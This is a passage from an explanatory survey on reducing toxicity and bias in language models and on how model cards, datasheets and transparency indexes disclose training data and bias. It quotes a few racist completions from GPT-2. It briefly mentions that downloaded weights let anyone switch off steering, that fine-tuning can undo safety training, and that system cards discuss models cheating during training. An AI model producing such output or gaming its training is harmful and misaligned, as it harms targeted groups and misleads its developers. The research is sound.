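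To steer the model, the researchers chose 30 attention heads, found the direction linked to toxicity in each, and shifted the head's activity away from that direction while the model was writing. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table shows toxicity on prompts from ToxiGen, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a correction damages its general use of language.

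| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Loss, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

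The correction that gave the lowest toxicity score, 2.6, also made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that it gave a typical correct word only 54% of its former probability. It is fairer to compare corrections that do similar damage. Medium steering of the 4chan version and strong steering of the clean version both left a loss of just under 2.9, but toxicity was 8.2 for the 4chan version and 19.8 for the clean one. Even weak steering of the 4chan version left toxicity lower than any correction of the clean version did, and it did little damage.

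Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. With more, the steered model became more toxic again, though it remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Preference training worked about equally well at 10% and 15%, while supervised fine-tuning gained little from any amount. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model had a smaller advantage under steering. With weak steering it scored 20.1, against 24.8 for the clean model.

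The best share could be quite different for a commercial model, which has many more parameters and trains on far more text than the 20 to 26 billion tokens used here. The method also depends on the correction staying in place. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch steering off, leaving a base model more toxic than the one trained on clean text. Hawkins and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can undo a developer's post-training, so this approach is riskier for a company that releases its weights than for one that runs the model itself.

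### Rewriting instead of deleting

Another option is to reword toxic passages while keeping their meaning. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen2.5 model rewrite a collection of hateful statements. They trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model on the original statements to make it more likely to use hateful words. At each step of the rewriting, their program compared the two models' probabilities and lowered the probability of words that the smaller model was particularly likely to use.

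The program wrote several versions at different temperatures and kept the one with the highest value of

λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Here t is the version's toxicity, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Shao and colleagues used λ = 0.5. A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.85, higher than a more faithful version with a toxicity of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.95, which would score 0.775.

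They then fine-tuned four base models on the rewritten statements. For GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%. For kinds of hate that the rewritten statements did not cover, it fell from 40% to 19%. The other three models improved by similar or larger amounts. But the writing became more repetitive, as the variety of word pairs in GPT2-XL's output fell by about half. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell by 1 to 4 points, depending on the model.

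When Qwen rewrote the statements without the comparison with the hateful model, GPT2-XL's figure fell only from 54% to 48%. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, polite rewriting by Llama had a similarly weak effect on stereotypes.

Shao and colleagues describe their method as removing toxicity at its source, but their models had already learned from ordinary web text before the fine-tuning. It is unknown whether rewriting an entire pretraining corpus would work as well, and doing so would take far more computing than deleting pages. Shao and colleagues also used the same toxicity classifier to choose the rewritten versions and to judge the models, which may make the results look better than they are.

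### Which goal does each method serve?

Trhlik and colleagues' model became less stereotyped when they deleted toxic sentences from its training text. Li and colleagues argue for adding toxic text, but the two findings may not conflict, because the teams measured their models at different stages. Trhlik and colleagues tested theirs straight after pretraining, and at that stage training on 4chan had also made Li and colleagues' model worse. Adding toxic text helped only after a correction, and only in toxicity scores. Stereotypes might not become easier to remove in the same way, because many appear in polite sentences.

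The right choice therefore depends on what the developer plans to release. Filtering out toxic text makes most sense for a base model that people will use without further training, since no later step will suppress what it has learned. For a moderation classifier, the evidence favours keeping toxic text or even adding more. A company that controls its assistant's post-training may also benefit from keeping some toxic text, although so far the evidence comes from a very small model. Rewriting is most useful for someone who wants to fine-tune a model on a modest amount of text and can accept less varied writing.

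Representing minorities fairly is a separate goal, and changing the amount of abuse in a corpus does little to achieve it. A model trained on more 4chan posts learns more about insults aimed at gay people, but nothing about a village wedding. It needs pages like the blogger's to learn about that, and a developer has to read a sample of the text a filter discards to find out whether it removes such pages.

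## What should a model card say about training data and bias?

People who use a model usually can't read the pages that a filter discarded, as its developer can, so they depend on what the developer publishes about the text and the model's results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard document for this purpose, one or two pages long, with nine sections. One of its example cards is for Perspective, a toxicity classifier.

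| Section | What it should contain | Their card for Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Neural network, Jigsaw, 2017 |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and unsuitable uses | Supporting human moderators; not fully automated moderation or judging individuals |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
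| Metrics | Measures, cutoffs and uncertainty | How well scores separate toxic from harmless comments for each group |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing it | Artificial sentences with different group names inserted |
| Training data | As much detail as for the test data, if possible | Comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*; full set secret |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Results by group name for versions 1 and 5 |
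| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and steps to reduce them | Ignores a commenter's history, for privacy |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups and further tests | Test sentences cover only a few kinds of comment |

Mitchell and colleagues based the list of unsuitable uses on the warning labels for food and toys. The list should cover uses that people might easily mistake for intended ones, such as running a classifier on texts that are too short for it. But no developer can foresee every use. Many researchers later used Perspective to filter training text, a use that its model card doesn't mention.

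A model card should report results by group because an average can hide poor results for some groups. For example, an overall score would not have revealed that version 1 of Perspective did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". Version 5 treated groups more equally, so a card written for version 1 would be out of date for version 5.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why cards should also cover combinations of groups. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

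If the training data is secret, Mitchell and colleagues ask for at least a basic breakdown by group. For a toxicity classifier, this could include how many training comments mention gay people and what share of those the labellers marked as toxic. Steed and colleagues later found that this share helps to predict a classifier's false alarms, so even a short breakdown would be useful to users.

### Documents about the text

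*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a separate document for the data, named after the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, a dataset's creators answer about 50 questions on why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and how they distribute and maintain it.

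Many of Gebru and colleagues' questions are relevant to web text. They ask when people wrote the text and when the dataset's creators collected it, which groups it identifies and in what proportions, and whether it contains offensive material. They also ask whether the creators kept the raw data. Dodge and colleagues checked what C4's blocklist removed, but nobody can check a filter this way without the raw data.

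Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they had their own section, so the researchers spread those questions among the other sections. The researchers also want people rather than software to write the answers, because a team that has to explain its choices may decide to change them.

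*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a document specifically for language data. A data statement explains why the dataset's creators chose the texts, and describes the texts' language variety, genre, topics and the situation in which people wrote them. It also describes the people who wrote and labelled the texts, including their age, gender, race, native language and social class. The full version comes with a summary of 60 to 100 words for papers that reuse the data.

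One example data statement describes about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had collected to study hate speech. They searched for contentious terms, including the initials of an Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to that show, and most of the racist tweets were about Islam. A developer who wants to detect racism against Black people can see from this that the collection may be a poor choice. The statement also describes the people who labelled the tweets. Sixteen were experts in intersectional feminism, of whom 13 were women and 11 were white Europeans. The other 1,065 were paid online workers, and only their country of residence is known.

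Users need a document about the training data as well as a model card. If a card reports many false alarms on comments about gay people, the cause could be the base model's corpus or the labelled comments, so a user has to know about both to investigate. But a description of the data can't replace test results, since Steed and colleagues' classifier stayed biased even when trained on balanced biographies.

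Bender and Friedman illustrate the risk of undocumented training data with an imaginary American hospital that detects disease outbreaks from tweets. The system works well there but fails at a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, because the component that recognises English was trained only on edited British and American text and discards most of the local tweets. The second hospital would not have foreseen this from good test results in the United States, but it could have from a data statement for that component.

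Often the information no longer exists. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a team that scrapes social media may be unable to find out who wrote the posts, although figures for the whole population of users can sometimes help. Bender and Friedman recommend stating what is unknown. The current version of their format, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) explain in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has separate fields for preprocessing, limitations and maintenance. Datasheets also remain a standard recommendation, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to add a training dataset to their registers without one.

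### What did OpenAI disclose about GPT-2?

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019, based on Mitchell and colleagues' format. Hugging Face quotes the card's main warnings. OpenAI does not support uses that require the generated text to be true, and it advises against building GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studies the biases relevant to that use. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the 774-million- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions, and concluded that all versions need similar caution.

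The advice about deployment is more useful than a general warning because a company planning a customer-service chatbot can see from it that there is work to do before launch. However, the company must still decide which groups to test, how to test them and what result would be good enough.

The comparison of model sizes is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one model writes something derogatory in 20 of 100 completions and another does so in 30 of 100. That 10-point gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level, so a small test can easily miss a real difference. Without the number of completions, a reader can't tell how large a gap had to be for OpenAI to detect it. Two models with equal scores could also both be severely biased.

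OpenAI compared only the two largest of GPT-2's four versions. It left out the smallest, a 124-million-parameter model that people download from Hugging Face about 10 million times a month. In its announcement of the largest version, OpenAI described its study of bias as "qualitative" and "in-house", and said that its tests were not comprehensive. That description is hard to reconcile with a claim about statistical significance, unless OpenAI also ran a quantitative test.

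Hugging Face added examples from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the model card, with five completions each for "The White man worked as a" and "The Black man worked as a". The white man's jobs included plumber and journalist. The Black man's included police sergeant and car salesman, but also "slave" and "a man-eating monster". These examples show that GPT-2 can produce racist text, but not how often. If 5% of all completions were racist, a sample of five would contain none 77% of the time.

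### What is missing from the RoBERTa card?

RoBERTa's developers didn't write a model card, so Hugging Face's staff wrote one. The card lists the five datasets RoBERTa was trained on, but gives dates only for the news articles, which the developers collected between September 2016 and February 2019. It also reports scores on eight standard tests of English, including 94.8 on a test of judging whether film reviews are positive or negative.

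RoBERTa's model card gives a developer enough information to decide that the model is a reasonable starting point for an English classifier. Hugging Face recommends it for tasks that require judging a whole text and directs people who want to generate text to models like GPT-2. But the card doesn't give separate results for different groups of people, so a developer can't tell whether a classifier built on RoBERTa is likely to treat comments about gay people fairly. The card also doesn't rule out any harmful uses or recommend any tests.

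Some of these gaps are hard for an outsider to fill. Hugging Face's staff could describe what RoBERTa is good for, but only its developers know which uses they intended or which risks they considered. But anyone can measure results by group by downloading RoBERTa, fine-tuning it and counting the false alarms, as Steed and colleagues did.

### Rewriting a generic warning

Suppose a company fine-tunes RoBERTa to detect hate speech and writes on its card, "The training data contains unfiltered internet text, so this classifier may be biased." A more useful disclosure might look like the one below. The classifier and its figures are invented, but the description of RoBERTa's corpus is real.

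| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Base model | RoBERTa, pretrained on about 160 GB of English news, books, Wikipedia, story-like web text and pages shared on Reddit |
| Labelled text | 40,000 comments from three public forums, January 2023 to June 2025; half chosen at random, half found by searching for 60 abusive terms |
| Filters | Software removed duplicates, comments under five words and anything it did not recognise as English; effect on dialects unknown |
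| Writers | Age, gender and race unknown |
| Labellers | 24 paid workers in the United States, 16 of them white; three read each comment along with its thread |
| Intended use | Choosing which comments a human moderator should read |
| Uses ruled out | Automatic deletion or bans, judging a person's character, languages other than English |
| Cutoff | Flags comments that score 0.7 or more |

The line about search terms matters because such searches also find harmless comments that use reclaimed slurs. The English filter could remove text written in dialect, as in Bender and Friedman's example. The most important addition is a table of false alarms, which also uses invented figures.

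| Harmless comments | Tested | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 250 | 5.0% | 4.4–5.6% |
| About Muslims | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 6.2–11.8% |
| About gay people | 400 | 48 | 12.0% | 8.8–15.2% |
| In African American English | 300 | 42 | 14.0% | 10.1–17.9% |
| About Black women | 50 | 8 | 16.0% | 5.8–26.2% |

The intervals come from a standard approximation, where p is the false-positive rate and n is the number of comments tested:

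p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With only 50 comments about Black women, the true rate could be close to the average or five times as high. The card should disclose this uncertainty and include a similar table for hateful comments that were missed.

These figures are also why the company rules out automatic deletion. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a month, 100 of them hateful, and the classifier finds 80 of those. It will also flag 5% of the 9,900 harmless comments, or 495, so about 86% of its flags will be wrong. A moderator can review the 575 flagged comments, but automatic deletion would remove the 495 harmless ones.

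The forum's users may discuss different subjects from the people who wrote the training comments, so the card should also require the forum's owner to run some tests before using the classifier:

1. Set the largest acceptable gap between any group's false-positive rate and the overall rate.
2. Label at least 400 harmless comments from the forum about each group that its users often discuss, and calculate the rates.
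3. Put different group names into the same sentences and compare the scores.
4. Repeat the tests after any change to the classifier or its cutoff.

If the owner allowed a gap of 5 points and found the same rates as in the table, the classifier would fail for comments about gay people and comments in African American English, and narrowly pass for comments about Muslims. For Black women, the owner would need to test more comments. The owner could not make any of these decisions from the generic warning.

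### GPT-4chan and the limits of a warning

Even a specific warning works only if people follow it. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racism and antisemitism are common. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, bots running the model had posted more than 30,000 times on the board within a few days.

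Kilcher's card was more specific than the RoBERTa card. It stated that the training posts dated from 2016 to 2019, listed the kinds of hatred the model was likely to produce, and strongly recommended against real-world use without strict limits. Yet Kilcher had already let the model post to people who didn't know it was a bot.

Hugging Face, which hosted the model, also relied on the warning at first. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer started on the model's page, the company's chief executive called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay because it might help researchers study toxic text. His conditions were that the card and Kilcher's video warn clearly about the model's problems, and that visitors not be able to run the model on the page itself.

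A doctor and safety researcher in the discussion proposed stricter controls, like those for medical data, that would require applicants to describe their research and sign an agreement before receiving GPT-4chan. Hugging Face quickly gated access to the model, then blocked downloads altogether. The company said it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure the model was used only for research, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and at least one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

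Kilcher challenged critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and existing models did not. He was right that anyone with the skill could fine-tune GPT-J on similar posts. But as The Gradient replies, a finished model saves that work, which makes hateful bots available to people who couldn't have trained one. Requiring registration would have let fewer of those people get the model, although it could not have stopped an approved researcher from sharing a copy.

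Developers still rely on statements of intent. Hugging Face hosts two later models that another developer trained on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023 and excluding the "politically incorrect" board. The developer says the models are only for research, but recommends them on the same page as fun to talk to.

Accurate test results can also mislead. Kilcher promoted GPT-4chan as more truthful than GPT-3 because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4chan could have scored higher just by answering more randomly. Mitchell and colleagues had already cautioned that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended outside audits in addition to model cards.

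### Fairness Cards

In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) ask developers to disclose how they tested for bias, in order to address misleading results. Their proposed Fairness Card would add to existing documents and apply to models that generate text, images or other content.

To show why it is needed, they used four kinds of prompt to have Qwen2.5, a small assistant from Alibaba, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They then counted the texts that contained any of 12 words they considered stereotypical, such as "submissive", "aggressive" and "traditional".

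| Texts with a listed word | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant's profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Hiring memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Suppose an auditor flags any group whose rate is above 5%. The auditor would flag all four groups with stories, none with hiring memos, only Christian men with profiles, and only Muslims with workplace incidents. If the auditor used only one kind of prompt, the conclusion about the model would therefore depend on which kind it was.

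This example somewhat exaggerates the problem because the word list includes "quiet" and "emotional", which are often harmless in a story, and the stories were longer than the other texts. A high rate for every group also doesn't show a difference between groups. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 9.5 points for stories, 3.5 for hiring memos, and 11.5, the largest, for workplace incidents. The choice of prompt still matters, but less than the contrast between "all" and "none" suggests.

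In another test, Vladimirova and colleagues told a Mistral model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. With one version of the prompt and a low temperature, the model chose Elena as the manager in 50% of its answers and Philippe in 26%. At a higher temperature, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so Philippe led by only one answer. It is safer to conclude that Elena's lead disappeared than to call this a reversal, as the researchers do.

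A Fairness Card has eight required parts:

- the model's version and how people access it
- intended and unsuitable uses
- the kinds of harm that the tests cover
- the groups and combinations of groups
- the prompts, settings and number of samples
- the measures and the rule for passing or failing
- steps to reduce bias and their side effects
- plans for monitoring the model after release

Developers also need to report how often the model refuses requests about each group. Otherwise, a model that refused to write about Muslims at all could appear unbiased because it produced no stereotypes about them. Qwen2.5 almost never refused, so the experiment doesn't show how common this problem is.

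For GPT-2, such a card would have included the prompts and sample sizes behind OpenAI's claim of no significant difference. For a commercial chatbot, it would also have to cover the system prompt and safety filters, since these can change the answers even when the model stays the same. But the card would not have to say much about the training text beyond a date, so users would still need a datasheet or data statement.

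Vladimirova and colleagues discuss the objection that developers might treat the card as a box-ticking exercise. They reply that the card standardises what developers disclose and does not certify that a model is fair. They also accept that a developer could choose only prompts that make the model look good. A company could test Qwen2.5 only with hiring memos, report this honestly and still meet the card's requirements. Readers could at least see what the company had left out, and an independent auditor could repeat the test with stories.

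## How much do published model cards and system cards disclose?

Few published cards contain everything that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models that Hugging Face hosted on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used an automated keyword search to identify which sections of the cards developers had filled in.

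| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were about four times as likely to describe a model's training as to describe its limitations. A limitations section might cover only technical matters, such as the longest text the model can read. About 30% of limitations sections, or roughly 5% of all cards, discussed problems with the data. One typical sentence, close to the wording of Hugging Face's RoBERTa card, describes the training data as "unfiltered text from the internet" that "may contain all sorts of biases".

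The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjusting for the type of model. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so many of the newer cards may have come from people sharing quick experiments.

More recent counts are higher, but they come from smaller samples. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and test scores, about 60% mentioned bias or fairness, and about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. The researchers say that safety-critical topics often appear in fewer than half of the cards, but the only figure they give below half is for interpretability, at about 20%. Their more serious finding is that many cards mention bias without detail. They don't explain how they chose the 100 cards, so the difference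 from 2022 may not be a real improvement.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. All but two had a card, and a keyword search found a word related to harmful bias in 183 of the cards (37%). The search can't distinguish a bias test from a one-line disclaimer, so the share of cards that report bias test results is probably much lower.

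A closer reading of 48 unusually good cards supports this. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) chose the cards from those of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face. They kept only base models whose English cards had at least 1,000 words, and took no more than one card from each organisation. They used a language model to sort the contents into an expanded version of Mitchell and colleagues' format, then corrected the result by hand.

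| Part of the card | Empty in how many of 48 cards |
|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 |
| Unsuitable uses | 19 |
| Processing of the training data | 20 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 |
| Cutoff for decisions | 45 |

Many of these models generate text or images, so they may not need a decision threshold. The lack of results for different groups is harder to excuse. Almost all of these developers named their training datasets, but only four reported anything about combinations of groups, such as Black women.

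*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten cards it compared with published AI ethics guidelines. All ten described the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Four of the five cards that earlier studies had praised included a risk assessment, but only two of the five chosen from models trending on Hugging Face did.

### What do the largest developers disclose?

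Hugging Face's totals include thousands of hobby projects, so we can learn little from them about the companies behind the most widely used chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. Twelve questions cover how the company acquired its training data, five cover the data's properties, such as its size and languages, and another five cover the model's risks and whether anyone tested for them. The table shows how many points eight of the companies earned.

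| Company and model | Acquiring data (of 12) | Properties of data (of 5) | Risks (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 13 companies averaged 31% on data acquisition and 15% on data properties. Without IBM, which had perfect scores on both, the averages would be 25% and 8%. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned only one point on data properties, for disclosing the size of their data. Of the eight companies in the table, only IBM disclosed which languages or subject areas the text covered.

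OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents describe some of their models' risks but disclose very little about the text used to train them. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models' weights, but they aren't open about their training data either.

A company could get a perfect score on the Index's data questions without disclosing much of what matters for bias, such as how much of the text is hateful, who wrote it, or whether the filters discard more text about some groups than others. It also wouldn't need to run the kind of check that Dodge and colleagues ran on C4.

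The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers had made several questions stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own tended to score higher. This can't explain why OpenAI earned only one point on data acquisition, because it wrote its own report.

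Mamirov and colleagues scored some of the same companies very differently from the Index. Their method searches the web for a model's public documents, then has three language models vote on how fully the documents cover each topic. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% by this method, but xAI's 14 out of 100 in the Index was the joint lowest score.

The two teams assessed different versions of Grok and gave points for different things. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 of their 100 points to safety tests and severe risks such as cyberattacks. Only three points are for tests of bias and fairness, and 13 are for describing the training data and how the developer processed it. A company that disclosed nothing about either could still score 84. These weights come from a table that lists 36 topics, although the paper's text mentions only 23.

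A company can publish a great deal about a model and still reveal little about bias. Large developers often publish a system card with a new model, a longer report on safety and testing than a model card. According to short descriptions of these documents, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 concentrates on attempts by outside experts to make the model misbehave, biological and cyber risks, and deception. Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrates on risks from autonomous work, cheating during training, and the model's own welfare. Meta's documents for Llama 4 emphasise environmental impact, safeguards and fine-tuning. The descriptions are too short to rule out bias tests, but they show that bias is not a main subject of the documents.

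NVIDIA declined to take part in the Index, but its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra reports a gender imbalance in the training text, which shows that a large developer can publish such measurements. Reporting this imbalance is more useful than calling the text "unfiltered", because a developer who plans to use the model for job adverts would know to test for gender bias first.

### Why do the gaps persist?

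In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had published and documented generative models. Some doubted that bias can be measured at all. One called bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document and compared them to sarcasm, which differs between cultures. Another had tested an image-and-text model for gender, race and age bias because a well-known test was easy to run, but had not tested it for made-up facts because few other companies did.

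This doubt is more reasonable for a chatbot than for a classifier. People may disagree about whether a story is stereotyped, and the result can depend on the prompt, as Vladimirova and colleagues found with Qwen2.5. The developer of a hate-speech classifier can count the false alarms for each group and disclose who labelled the comments.

Other developers worried about the law. One had trained on copyrighted material and feared legal trouble from distributing it. Developers in this position might disclose a dataset's size but leave out details that could reveal a violation. Commercial secrecy was another reason to withhold information. One developer feared that competitors would use a published dataset to build a rival product, and another needed a vice president's approval to release any data.

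Wan and colleagues also point to copyright lawsuits and competition, but argue that these pressures can't explain why IBM disclosed everything they asked about its data while others disclosed nothing. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Those customers may ask more questions about data than users of free chatbots do.

Marketing is a better explanation for missing bias results than copyright or secrecy, because developers can publish a table of false alarms by group without revealing where their training text came from. One developer asked Tang and colleagues, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another could have run safety tests but preferred to report results that would help sell the model.

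Two developers told the researchers that their sections on bias and limitations had drawn no useful feedback, even though one of their teams had removed data at people's request and tried to provoke harmful output. The interviews can't show how common these reasons are, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and partly from developers of popular models.

User demand does not seem to be closing the gap. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered safety and related topics. The company that made the model mattered much more. Liang and colleagues had found fuller cards among the most downloaded models, but they compared these cards with every card on the site, including those for models hardly anyone used.

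### Do fine-tuned models repeat the base model's warning?

Some model cards for adapted models include information about the original model. Liang and colleagues quote a card for a model built on BERT, which warns that it may have "the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". Toma and colleagues note that cards for adapted models often extend the original card, as with a compressed version of Llama 2 whose card combines text about both models. However, Tang and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuned models often have less documentation than the models they came from.

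It is unclear how often developers repeat the warning, but few probably did in 2022. Liang and colleagues found sentences about a model's own limitations, including inherited bias, in 27% of the limitations sections they analysed, or about 5% of all cards. Some of those sentences concerned only technical limits. The estimate is rough because the software that grouped the sentences by topic may have missed some, and many of the cards were for image or speech models.

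A warning copied from the original model's card has limited value because it describes a different model. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions could make an assistant several times as toxic. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic text. In such cases, copying the original card's toxicity score would badly mislead users.

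It is better to repeat the tests on the new model, but it is often unclear who should do this. Some developers in the interview study thought the company that made the base model should document bias, while others left it to whoever would deploy the finished model. If everyone involved leaves the testing to someone else, nobody tests the model that people use.

### Does a fuller card change what people do?

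Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards lead to more downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the study then wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes and ran to about 600 words on average. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards did not change:

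effect = change for models with new cards − change for the other models

They added the cards in two batches. Weekly downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch and by 2.4% for the other models, so the new cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the other models. Across both batches, downloads of models with new cards rose by an average of about 12%.

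The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they added the second batch a week later, and its three weeks also included Thanksgiving (November 24). Chance is at least as good an explanation for the difference, since downloads vary a lot and both batches were small.

Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card works as a warning. A user who learns from a card that a classifier often flags harmless comments about gay people may decide not to download it, so the experiment might count a successful warning as a failure. Researchers could test whether cards make people more careful by giving developers the same model with different cards and seeing who tests it for bias before using it.

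The interviews suggest that many people would not read the card closely. One developer found model cards too long and preferred to learn by trying the model out. Another said users skip the documentation and ask about a model on Discord, a chat service. People also downloaded GPT-4chan despite explicit warnings, although some may have wanted it for research.

### Can a language model write the card?

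If developers don't have time to write cards, a language model could draft them. Toma and colleagues built a program that has a language model fill in a card template using the files published with a model, such as its research paper and configuration settings. They used it to write new cards for the 48 models they had studied.

Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the new cards against the files each card cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had an average of 1.4 incorrect parts out of 34, so about 2% of all parts were wrong. The researchers did not confirm the verdicts by hand, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

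In about 60% of the errors, the card contradicted its source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, such as one card's claim, based on a model's name, that the model specialised in a particular language.

The drafts were weaker on the subjects that matter most for bias. They left the training datasets blank for 17 models, compared with three in the human-written cards. In the easier task of sorting existing cards into the template, the language model invented or misread something in 15 of the 48 ethics sections (31%), compared with 10% of sections overall. A person should therefore check the ethics section before anyone publishes the card.

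Missing information limits how much better card-writing software could help. A program can describe a bias test for a developer, but somebody still has to run the test. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 2,541 models and datasets for testing programs that write cards. While preparing it, they had three language models draft each card separately. The drafts were very similar on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little information about them. They also found that programs that filled in more of a card tended to be less faithful to the source.

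### Are cards enough for people who build on open models?

Once a company has released a model's weights, other people can alter the model and share new versions without the company's knowledge. Chae and colleagues argue that model cards alone aren't enough to manage the resulting risks, partly because their warnings are too vague. A developer may state in a card that a model can produce harmful content, but not describe what they tested or when the safeguards failed.

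Cards also often omit which other models were used to train the one being released. A developer may train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of good answers, and any bias in the other model can then spread to the new one. A card that listed only web crawls would leave out these possible sources of bias.

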